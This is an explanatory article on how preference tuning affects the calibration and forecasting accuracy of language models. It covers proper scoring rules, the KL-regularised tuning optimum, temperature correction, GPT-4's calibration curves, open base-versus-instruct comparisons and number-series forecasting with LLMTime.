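# How preference tuning affects the accuracy of language-model forecasts

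## Forecast scoring and what preference tuning changes

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first pretrain the network to predict a very large amount of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it is given. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model, which follows instructions and answers questions. Much of post-training is preference tuning, in which people compare answers and developers train the model further towards the kind those people prefer.

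People also use language models to forecast. A model can give a probability that a central bank will cut interest rates by December, and anyone can score that forecast in January. Pretraining resembles forecasting because the model makes a vast number of small predictions and is penalised for misplaced probability. Preference tuning instead rewards answers that raters prefer. A rater who compares two answers in October does not know what the bank will do in December, and may favour the one that sounds more confident. This raises the suspicion that preference tuning damages forecasts that the base model could have made well. Testing that suspicion requires a way to score forecasts and an account of what each stage of training optimises.

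### Scoring a probability

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability q and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(q − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a running benchmark of machine forecasts, treats this as the score of an uninformed forecaster.

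If an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who reports q has an expected squared-error score of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², where lower is better. The 0.21 comes from chance, and no forecast can remove it. The second term is zero only at q = 70%, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats the property as essential to any serious evaluation of forecasts. The absolute error |q − o|, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, lacks this property. Its expected value here is 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling as q rises, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating and reporting 100%.

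The log score is also strictly proper. It is the negative log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. On the 70% event, a forecaster who honestly says 70% expects a score of 0.61 (with natural logarithms), against 0.69 for saying 50%. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A 99% forecast of something that doesn't happen gets a log score of 4.6 but a Brier score of 0.98, and the Brier score cannot exceed 1.

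Forecasts of quantities, such as next month's hospital admissions, need a score for whole distributions. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the Brier score to the forecast probability that the outcome falls at or below each possible threshold, then integrates over the thresholds. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give an equivalent form that can be computed directly from samples: the average distance from the samples to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two samples. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to turn out to be 10 or 20. A forecast that puts half its weight on each value has an expected CRPS of 2.5, while one that puts all its weight on either value has an expected CRPS of 5. The CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error.

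All these scores rank the true distribution best, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. A finding based on Brier scores may therefore not hold under the CRPS.

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average departure from that ideal. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) computes ECE in the standard way. It sorts a model's answers into ten bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. A forecaster with an ECE of zero can still make imperfect forecasts.

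### Calibrated and useless

The expected value of any proper score splits into three parts, which for the Brier score read:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the event happens when the forecaster gives that number. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency f, so it measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. Uncertainty equals f(1 − f), which depends only on the events.

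In a hypothetical town, it rains on 30% of days. Half the days are settled, with a 10% chance of rain, and half are unsettled, with a 50% chance. Three forecasters work there.

| Forecaster | Settled days | Unsettled days | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the average | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Reads the sky | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
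| Reads the sky, overconfident | 0% | 90% | 0.085 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.255 |

The forecaster who quotes the average every day is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but tells the town nothing about any particular day. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast. The overconfident forecaster scores worst of the three, slightly worse than saying 50% every day, but provides exactly as much information as the forecaster who scores best. With a long enough record of the overconfident forecasts, anyone could learn to read "0%" as 10% and "90%" as 50%, and so match the best forecaster's score of 0.17. Relabelling can't improve the climatological forecast in this way because it is the same every day.

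A model's forecasts are easy to repair if preference tuning has only inflated its confidence, but not if tuning has destroyed its ability to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Neither a Brier score nor an expected calibration error (ECE) is enough on its own to show which has happened.

### Why base models tend towards calibration

Pretraining minimises the log score, which machine learning calls log loss or cross-entropy. For each passage x in the training text, the loss is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gave to the passage. This is the sum of the losses on the individual tokens. Because the log score is strictly proper, only a model whose probabilities exactly match the distribution of the text achieves the lowest possible loss, and such a model would be calibrated on every token.

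No real model reaches the minimum of a proper loss, and a model that gets part of the way is not necessarily calibrated. Minimizing the loss ensures calibration only if the model is flexible enough. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a small counterexample. Points of one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and points of the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so even the curve with the lowest log loss is badly miscalibrated.

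They prove that a model is close to calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss much. Large neural networks can learn such adjustments in their own layers, so long training plausibly leaves few that would still help much, though this has not been proven. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact version for language models. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every passage above some threshold probability by a factor s, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss has the same size as the gap between the total probability the model gives those passages and their actual share of the text. If there is a gap, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training has not finished. Having no gap is a weak form of calibration, since it is checked at only one threshold and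 a model that gave every passage the same probability would also pass.

A forecast is usually an answer that can be phrased in many ways, rather than a single token. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the meaning of answers. Suppose that on questions where a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, across all its phrasings, it is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of those phrasings would reduce the loss, so a well-trained base model should already have done it. But the correction has to begin with the first token, so the network must represent how likely it is to end up at each answer before it writes anything. That is plausible for a trivia question and much less so for a problem that takes a page of working.

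The argument also applies to predicting text, which differs from predicting events. When a training document discusses an election, the log loss scores the model on the words that followed, which may be a pundit's prediction and not the result, so a model that perfectly predicted the words of overconfident pundits would be overconfident too. Questions about events after the training data ends may also be unlike anything the model was corrected on in training, and Nakkiran and colleagues have to assume that the test questions resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. There is therefore good reason to expect decent token probabilities from base models on familiar kinds of question, but less reason to expect them on questions about events after the training data ends.

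### From base model to chat model

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions paired with carefully written responses and continue training with the same log loss, now computed on the responses. The loss is still proper, but the model is now learning how the writers of those responses answer. If they reply "Yes" without qualification to questions that warrant a 70% probability, even a proper loss will train the model to do the same.

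Preference tuning comes next, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which runs as follows.

1. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. This happens many thousands of times.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer y a number r(y), and the standard recipe fits these numbers so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). Equal rewards mean a coin toss.
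3. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well.

The raters' judgments are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites annotator agreement rates of 68% and 72% in two influential RLHF projects.

Left alone, the third step goes too far. Korbak and colleagues show that a model trained purely to maximise reward ends up producing only its highest-scoring answer, and this would happen even with a flawless reward. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Write b(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and t(y) for the tuned model's. Training then maximises

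average reward under t − β × KL(t‖b)

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(t(y)/b(y)) over the tuned model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The constant β sets the price of departure.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs of better and worse answers, but without a reward model or reinforcement learning. For each pair, it measures how much each answer's probability has changed relative to the starting model, then adjusts the network to widen the difference in favor of the better answer. The adjustments get smaller as the difference grows, and β again controls how far the model moves.

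### The optimum, and an example

The penalised objective has an exact solution. With a few lines of algebra, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out in full, the objective becomes a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the tuned model and one particular distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, so the best the tuned model can do is to equal that distribution:

t(y) = b(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

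Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. DPO has the same target because it uses the same formula, solved for the reward. The difference in reward between two answers equals β times the difference in their log(t/b), and DPO fits this quantity to the raters' choices.

When a question has only two answers, "Yes" and "No", tuning multiplies the odds of "Yes" by exp(A/β), where A is the reward for "Yes" minus the reward for "No".

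Suppose a base model gives "Yes" a probability of 70%, which is correct. The odds are 7 to 3, or about 2.33. If "Yes" has a reward advantage of 2β, tuning multiplies the odds by e², about 7.39, which raises them to 17.2 and the probability to about 94.5%. The expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.21 + (0.945 − 0.7)², or about 0.27, and the expected log score rises from 0.61 to 0.91. Both are worse than the scores for always forecasting 50%, which are 0.25 and 0.69. On the Brier score, any reward advantage above roughly 1.35β makes the tuned forecast worse than always forecasting 50%.

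Even a weak preference can produce an advantage of 2β. If β is 0.1, the advantage is 0.2, which under the reward model's formula means that raters choose the "Yes" answer 55% of the time. The same advantage can arise when raters know the outcome. If they award 1 to the answer that proves right and 0 to the other, "Yes" earns 0.7 on average and "No" earns 0.3. The advantage is then 0.4, which is 2β when β is 0.2. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states more generally that the optimum has the same form whether the reward comes from human preference or from a check on correctness.

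Average reward is q × r(Yes) + (1 − q) × r(No), where q is the probability of "Yes". This is linear in q, so, like the plain gap |q − o| earlier, it is best at one end, and the reward term always pushes the model towards certainty in the answer with the higher reward. Only the KL penalty counteracts this, by pulling the model towards the starting model's probabilities, whatever they are. With β at zero, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the objective does not refer to the base model. Calibration survives to the extent that the tuned model inherits it from the starting model. Nakkiran and colleagues accordingly say that their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF or DPO, though it does not rule it out.

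In theory, preference tuning can preserve a model's forecast probabilities. He et al. separate a model's uncertainty about the answer from its uncertainty about the format, such as whether to open with a verdict or with some reasoning. If the reward depended only on format, tuning would change how often each format appears but not the odds of "Yes" against "No" within each format, which would be ideal for forecasting. From experiments on open models, He et al. conclude that common tuning methods change both kinds of uncertainty.

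The formula also implies that the damage is repairable if "Yes" has the same advantage of 2β on every question. Every forecast would then have its odds inflated by a factor of 7.39, and dividing the odds by 7.39 would recover the base model's forecasts. Resolution would not change. But if the advantage varied between questions for reasons unrelated to the outcome (raters might prefer optimistic answers about medicine and pessimistic ones about politics), the forecasts would be in the wrong order, and no single correction could restore it.

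Actual training only approaches this optimum, because it stops after a limited number of steps and the network may be unable to represent the target distribution. The example shows which direction training pushes the model, but measurements are needed to determine the size of the effect.

### Where to read the forecast

Researchers obtain forecasts from language models in three ways, and tuning can affect each differently.

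The most direct way to get a forecast from a model is to read its token probabilities. The question is worded so that the answer is a single token, such as "Yes" or "B", and the forecast is the probability the model assigns to each option. The sharpening example applies directly to this method. OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning use it too; Kalai and colleagues reprint them, and the next section examines them. A study by He and colleagues found that without worked examples in the prompt, base models put little probability on any of the answer letters, because they often continue with some other text. This formatting problem makes them look underconfident, but a handful of examples largely fixes it.

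Another way to get a forecast is to ask the model to state a probability. ForecastBench does this, as do most forecasting tournaments that admit chat models. A stated "70%" also consists of tokens, so the formula still holds, but it now describes the choice between writing "70%" and writing "95%". Sharpening that choice does not necessarily make the forecast overconfident. If a base model varies between "60%", "70%" and "80%", and raters favour the middle figure, tuning would make the model write "70%" nearly every time. Its token probabilities would be concentrated on one string, but the forecast would be no worse. If reward models favour confident answers, however, tuning raises the stated number itself. Overconfident token probabilities are therefore weak evidence about stated probabilities.

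The last way is to sample many answers and use their spread. Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 responses per question, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. For a numerical quantity, the samples form a forecast distribution that the CRPS can score. Collapse directly harms this forecast. In the earlier example of a quantity equally likely to be 10 or 20, samples that all give one of those values have twice the expected CRPS of samples split evenly between them.

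Evidence from sampled answers is mixed, even in question answering. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) estimated confidence from ten samples per question on TriviaQA. One model, tuned by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12, better than its base model's 0.146. Another, tuned by reinforcement learning alone, had an ECE of 0.156, which was 0.042 worse than its base model's. Both tuned models write out their reasoning before they answer, which itself affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models lose their calibration on mathematics problems when they reason first. They become underconfident, because the most common answer is nearly always right but makes up only a weak plurality of the samples. Comparing a base model that answers at once with a chat model that reasons first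 therefore mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of reasoning.

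## GPT-4's calibration curves and later tests on open models

The best-known evidence that tuning harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The plots cover a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test spanning 57 academic and professional subjects. OpenAI binned the four answer letters for each question by the token probability GPT-4 gave them, then plotted how often the letters in each bin were correct. The base model followed the line of perfect calibration closely, with an ECE of 0.007. After RLHF, the ECE was 0.074.

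Tuning barely changed GPT-4's accuracy. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. The report is still a standard reference for the contrast between accuracy and calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, cites it for the claim that tuning hurts calibration even when accuracy improves.

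OpenAI disclosed little that would help explain the change. It withheld the model's size and architecture, the training hardware and computing power, how the training data was constructed, and the training method. The report does not identify the MMLU questions behind the plots or give GPT-4's accuracy on them. It also shows no version between the base model and the final one, so readers cannot tell the effect of preference tuning from that of any supervised fine-tuning before it.

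An ECE of 0.074 looks small partly because each question contributes four probabilities. A model that put 100% on one letter every time and was right on 86.4% of questions, GPT-4's score on the full MMLU, would have a gap of 0.136 on the chosen letters. The other letters would each get 0% but be correct about 4.5% of the time, so the average gap over all four letters would be only 0.068. An ECE of 0.074 is therefore compatible with very strong sharpening, if the subset was about as hard as the full test and the ECE weights each bin by its size.

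A test on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam had a more favourable result. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its chosen answer an average probability of 0.96. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. This shows that a newer model can be far better calibrated than an older one, but it does not measure how much tuning worsens calibration.

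### Repair by a single temperature

Eight months before the GPT-4 report, researchers at Anthropic had seen the same problem and found a simple correction. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) mainly studied base models with up to 52 billion parameters. As a quick additional experiment, they plotted calibration curves for a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, and it looked very badly calibrated. Setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the curves on three evaluations.

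Temperature is a number T that divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, this divides the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by T. At T = 2.5, a probability of 99.6% becomes 90%, 89% becomes 70%, 73% becomes 60%, and 50% does not change.

At the optimum, tuning adds A/β to the base model's log-odds, where A is the reward advantage of "Yes" and β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the base model. If A is proportional to the base model's log-odds, tuning multiplies all the log-odds by the same factor, and a single temperature can reverse the change exactly.

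Temperature can roughly undo the effect of a reward for correct answers. If raters award 1 to the right answer and 0 to the wrong one, and the base model's probability p is accurate, the reward advantage is 2p − 1. With β at one third, tuning raises 70% to about 89% and 95% to about 99.6%. A temperature of 2.5 brings these back to 69% and 91%. Temperature would not undo a uniform preference for "Yes", because that preference would raise some lower base-model probability to 50%, and temperature leaves 50% unchanged.

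On yes-or-no questions, changing the temperature only relabels the forecasts, as in the rain example, so it cannot restore a distinction that tuning has erased. A single temperature still worked, which suggests that RLHF had mostly stretched this model's probabilities and left much of their information intact.

However, a tuned model with a corrected calibration curve may still be less informative than its base model. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found good calibration without much knowledge in Pythia, a family of open base models. Pythia scored only slightly above chance on MMLU at every size, yet its ECE fell steadily as the models grew. The larger models were still mostly guessing, but with less confidence. To show that tuning had removed no information, Kadavath and colleagues would have had to compare how well the base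 and tuned models separated right answers from wrong ones.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) offers some evidence that RLHF causes a real loss and doesn't only stretch the scale of a model's confidence. It compared the token probabilities of Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, before and after RLHF, and found that they were generally worse afterward on both ECE and AUC. AUC depends on how confidence ranks the answers, so stretching the scale alone would not have changed it.

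A single temperature may also be too simple a correction. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that RLHF distorts calibration by varying amounts. They trained a small add-on to predict a separate temperature for each token, and report 10–50% better calibration than earlier correction methods on three benchmarks. This is consistent with the Anthropic result, since a single temperature can remove most of the error even if the error varies from case to case. Kadavath and colleagues themselves warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature could not fix.

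The correction also applies only to token probabilities. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that even at the maximum temperature, models preferred phrases expressing certainty to those expressing doubt.

### Which stage of tuning causes the damage

Open models let researchers examine the stages of post-training separately. Zhu and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, an open base model, and measured calibration on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, and answering MMLU questions. Supervised fine-tuning worsened calibration on all three, and more so when another language model had written the training answers. The preference-tuning stage, RLHF, then left calibration roughly unchanged.

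In tests of 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU, He and colleagues found that confidence rose with supervised fine-tuning and again with preference tuning, whether or not accuracy improved. Across seven tasks and models of up to 70 billion parameters, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model. These included Vicuna models, whose developers used supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations but did no preference tuning. A model can therefore become overconfident without RLHF of its own, although some of Vicuna's confidence may have come from imitating ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF.

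In the same experiments, worked examples fixed the base models' calibration but did little for the tuned models, so uncertainty about how to format an answer does not explain the tuned models' overconfidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the opposite pattern to Zhu and colleagues. They compared the base model Mistral-7B with two versions of it, one given only supervised fine-tuning and one given supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and measured calibration over the meanings of sampled answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the other two models were better calibrated, which fits the researchers' theory.

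The two results can both be right. The effect of supervised fine-tuning depends on who wrote the training answers, while the effect of preference tuning depends on how far training moves the model and what raters reward. The experiments also used different training data, and a model's probabilities for answer letters need not follow the same pattern as the spread of its sampled answers. Together, the results show that preference tuning can damage calibration, but they give little reason to attribute the whole difference between a base model and a chat model to it.

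In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues describe how preference tuning could do this damage through what they call preference collapse. This occurs when the tuned model's probability for the preferred of two answers, divided by its total probability for both, exceeds the proportion of people who prefer that answer.

The tuning formula predicts this when β is small, because a small β turns a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model. In the earlier example, where 55% of raters prefer one answer and β is 0.1, a model that gave that answer a 50% probability before tuning would give it about 88% afterward.

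Xiao and colleagues argue that preference collapse appears on multiple-choice questions as a strong preference for one option, with high confidence whether or not it is correct. They report the effect in open models from the Llama 3.1, Vicuna, Olmo 2 and Mistral families. They also argue that further training can calibrate some models without reducing their accuracy, while in others better calibration means lower accuracy. In their account, preference-tuned models usually belong to the first group, but excessive fine-tuning can push a model into the second. That agrees with Anthropic's warning about more intensive training.

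Fine-tuning does not always make calibration worse. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. But LLaVA-1.5 is built around Vicuna, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so its "before" version was not a purely pretrained model. The result shows that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the starting point and the task, but it is weak evidence of how calibration changes when a base model is turned into a chat model.

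### Six open models, with and without the chat format

Chat models normally receive questions inside a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Researchers who compare a base model with a chat model in its usual template therefore change both the training and the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effects of these two changes in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*.

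The researchers tested six pairs of open base and instruct models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 27 billion. Each base model answered MMLU questions from a plain prompt. Each instruct model answered them twice, first from the same plain prompt and then in its chat template. In each case, the researchers read the token probabilities of the four answer letters and took the most probable letter as the model's answer.

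On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised ECE by 0.131 and the Brier score by 0.065. Adding the chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 percentage points, ECE by 0.027 and the Brier score by 0.015. Most of the increase in ECE and Brier score therefore came from the training rather than the chat format.

The table gives results for three of the six pairs. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the Brier score from ignoring the model's confidence and giving every chosen answer a probability equal to the model's overall accuracy.

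| Model | Set-up | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if confidence always equals accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Base | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.123 | 0.192 |
| | Instruct, plain prompt | 78.6% | 0.080 | 0.141 | 0.168 |
| | Instruct, chat template | 79.3% | 0.109 | 0.143 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | Base | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.114 | 0.151 |
| | Instruct, plain prompt | 82.1% | 0.113 | 0.128 | 0.147 |
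| | Instruct, chat template | 83.2% | 0.137 | 0.143 | 0.140 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | Base | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.197 | 0.250 |
| | Instruct, plain prompt | 57.0% | 0.384 | 0.381 | 0.245 |
| | Instruct, chat template | 58.1% | 0.421 | 0.416 | 0.243 |

The effect of tuning varies widely between models. Before the template is added, tuning raises the ECE of the larger Llama model by only 0.022, but it raises that of the smaller Gemma model by 0.322. Without that Gemma model, the average increase would be about 0.093 instead of 0.131. Still, all six instruct models have a worse ECE and a worse Brier score than their base models, even though they choose the right answer more often.

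The last column gives the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to each model's average accuracy. The token probabilities of all six base models score better than this constant, but those of four of the six instruct models score worse when the chat template is used.

The smaller Gemma model is an extreme case. Its ECE and Brier score are both almost exactly 0.419, the value for a model that is always 100% certain and right 58.1% of the time. Its confidence barely varies in percentage points, but small differences, such as between 99.9% and 99.99%, might still separate its better answers from its worse ones. If so, a high temperature could widen those differences. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not try this correction in this experiment.

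The paper describes its calibration scores as covering all four answer options, but the values fit a calculation that uses only the chosen answer. A model that was always certain and right 58.1% of the time would have a Brier score of only 0.21 averaged over all four options, half of what the paper reports for the smaller Gemma model. The paper's ECEs are therefore not directly comparable with GPT-4's 0.074, which was calculated over all four options.

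The sample also appears to be small. Fifteen of the eighteen published accuracies correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 285, which would be five questions for each MMLU subject. An accuracy of 75% on 285 questions has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. The increases in ECE of 0.1 or more are too large to dismiss as noise, but the template's small effects on individual models may not be reliable.

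The instruct models also went through their developers' whole post-training process, of which preference tuning is only one part. The experiment is good evidence that modern post-training makes token probabilities overconfident on exam questions, but it cannot show how much of the effect comes from preference tuning.

### From exam answers to forecasts

These experiments treat the probability of an answer token as the model's confidence that the answer is right. A serious objection is that the probability of saying "A" is different from the probability that A is correct. Someone who thinks answer A is 80% likely and answer B 20% likely will say A every time they are asked for a single letter, and this is not overconfidence.

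In a base model, the probability of "A" is a reasonable estimate of the chance that A is right, if texts like the prompt continue with the right answer. Preference tuning instead pushes the model towards giving the best answer every time. A model could learn to do this while its internal estimate that A is right stayed at 80%, and a calibration plot would still show it as overconfident.

Given this objection, GPT-4's curves do not prove that RLHF damaged the model's knowledge of what was likely. The Anthropic temperature result supports the objection, because the token probabilities still contained information about uncertainty and only needed rescaling. But a forecast read directly from those probabilities is still overconfident, whatever the model represents internally. The objection also suggests that tuned models should do well when asked how confident they are, but when Sanz-Guerrero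 and colleagues asked models this in further experiments, the base models were still better calibrated.

Exam questions also differ from forecasts in that they have known answers, which raters can check. The best answer to an exam question is usually the one most likely to be correct, so training tends to push the model further towards answers it already favoured. Rescaling the model's probabilities with a single temperature can correct this kind of distortion. A rater comparing two answers about next year's election cannot check either and may prefer one for reasons unrelated to the outcome, which would cause distortions that no single temperature could correct.

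Exaggerated confidence also worsens the Brier score more when the outcome is hard to predict. If a model's favoured answer has a probability p of being right, reporting 100% instead of p adds (1 − p)² to the expected score. GPT-4's accuracy on the MMLU exam was 86.4%, and at that probability the penalty is about 0.018. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, it is 0.09, about five times as large. A more knowledgeable model could get close to 100% on an exam, but many future events will stay uncertain however capable the model is.

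These experiments also do not establish that base models are well calibrated about the future, because good calibration on one question format may not carry over to forecasts. Kadavath and colleagues got their good results when they showed the base model a list of lettered options. When they replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse. When they asked whether a proposed answer was true or false, which is closer to a yes-or-no forecast, their largest model was well calibrated over most of the range but overconfident near 0% and 100%.

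The same doubt applies to the temperature of 2.5, because the three evaluations on which it worked all had answers that were already known. Rescaling forecasts of events requires a record of earlier forecasts and their outcomes, and the correction that fits those may be quite different.

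## Base and chat models continuing number series

Number series test a model on real uncertainty, because it can't recall a value that isn't known yet, such as next month's electricity demand. They also suit base models, which can continue a list of past values as text. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early direct test of how tuning affects forecasts of such series. Its method, LLMTime, forecasts a series without training the model on it.

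### From digits to a forecast

LLMTime scales the series down so that most values fall below 1, then keeps a fixed number of decimal places, drops the decimal point and puts commas between time steps. With two decimal places, the values 0.123, 1.23 and 12.3 become "1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0". The spaces make GPT-3's tokenizer give each digit its own token. Without them, it would split 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit could produce entirely different tokens. Meta's LLaMA models already give each digit its own token, and adding spaces makes their forecasts worse.

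The model then continues the string, and each continuation is one possible future. Gruver and colleagues sampled about 20 continuations per series. They used the median of the samples at each time step as a single-number forecast and scored the whole set with the CRPS.

They also computed a likelihood directly from the token probabilities. Each digit narrows the interval in which the next value lies. Suppose the next value, after scaling, is 0.42, and the model had given a probability of 50% to a first digit of 4 and then 40% to a second digit of 2. The interval from 0.42 to 0.43 therefore had a probability of 20%. Spread evenly over a width of 0.01, that is a density of 20, and the loss is −log 20, or about −3.0. This is the log score applied to a quantity, and lower is still better. If tuning had cut the probability of the first digit from 50% to 5%, the loss would have been higher by 2.3.

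A chat model that has become overconfident in its digit predictions should do worse on both measures, especially the likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

Base models were good at continuing number series. The main test used Darts, a collection of eight real series that includes monthly airline passenger numbers. GPT-3 and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 beat specialised forecasting methods on both measures in aggregate. GPT-3 also matched or beat those methods on three series recorded after its training data ended (traffic in Istanbul, a chipmaker's share price and Turkish electricity demand), so memorisation is unlikely to explain its accuracy. Base models that scored higher on the MMLU exam also made better forecasts. If GPT-4 had followed this trend, it would have been the best forecaster.

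### GPT-4 and the LLaMA-2 chat models

GPT-4 had a significantly higher (worse) CRPS than GPT-3 on the Darts series. Gruver and colleagues think RLHF is a likely cause, and they point to OpenAI's finding that RLHF had damaged GPT-4's calibration on exam questions. But they also name two technical obstacles: they could not easily make GPT-4's tokenizer split numbers into single digits, and OpenAI's interface did not provide likelihoods.

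For GPT-3, the researchers chose the scaling and the number of decimal places separately for each series, by checking which settings gave the highest likelihood to a held-back stretch of past data. The lack of likelihoods from GPT-4 also prevented them from doing this, so they used one fixed setting throughout. The chat interface also caused difficulty. When GPT-4 received the numbers alone, it commented on them instead of continuing them, so the researchers had to add instructions to return only numbers.

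The sampling settings also differed. For GPT-4, the researchers used top-p sampling at 0.8, which discards the least likely tokens and so narrows the spread of the samples, however well calibrated the model is. For GPT-3, they used a temperature of 0.7, which also narrows the spread, but by a different amount. The GPT-3 model may also have been tuned. In a separate experiment on simple patterns, "GPT-3" was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with RLHF. If the Darts forecasts came from the same version, the comparison was between two tuned models.

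GPT-4's failures were consistent with a loss of calibration. On artificial series generated by a formula, such as a straight line plus a wave, it found and continued the pattern more consistently than GPT-3. On the real, noisy Darts series, its predictions were only slightly worse than GPT-3's, but its uncertainty was much less well calibrated. Overconfidence does no harm when the next value is certain, so a model that could still identify patterns but no longer estimate uncertainty well would produce these results. A model with artificially narrow samples would produce them too.

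The LLaMA-2 comparison is much cleaner because Meta released a chat version of every LLaMA-2 model, with the same tokenizer and open weights, so the researchers could compute both measures for both versions. The chat versions typically forecast much worse than their base versions. Larger chat models still forecast better than smaller ones, so tuning did not erase the benefit of general ability.

The LLaMA-2 result is good evidence that something in post-training harms numeric continuation, but it does not show whether the harm can be repaired. The researchers tried temperatures between 0.2 and 0.8 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and used 1.0 for the largest, all far below the 2.5 that corrected the overconfidence of Anthropic's RLHF model. The harm might therefore have been mostly overconfidence that a higher temperature would have removed.

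Preference tuning may also reduce accuracy in a way that no sampling temperature could repair. Gruver and colleagues attribute part of the base models' success to language models' tendency to repeat themselves, since repetition is the right forecast for a seasonal series. Raters presumably mark down repetitive answers, so preference tuning could weaken this tendency. The researchers did not test this, and GPT-4's success on regular artificial series is evidence against it.

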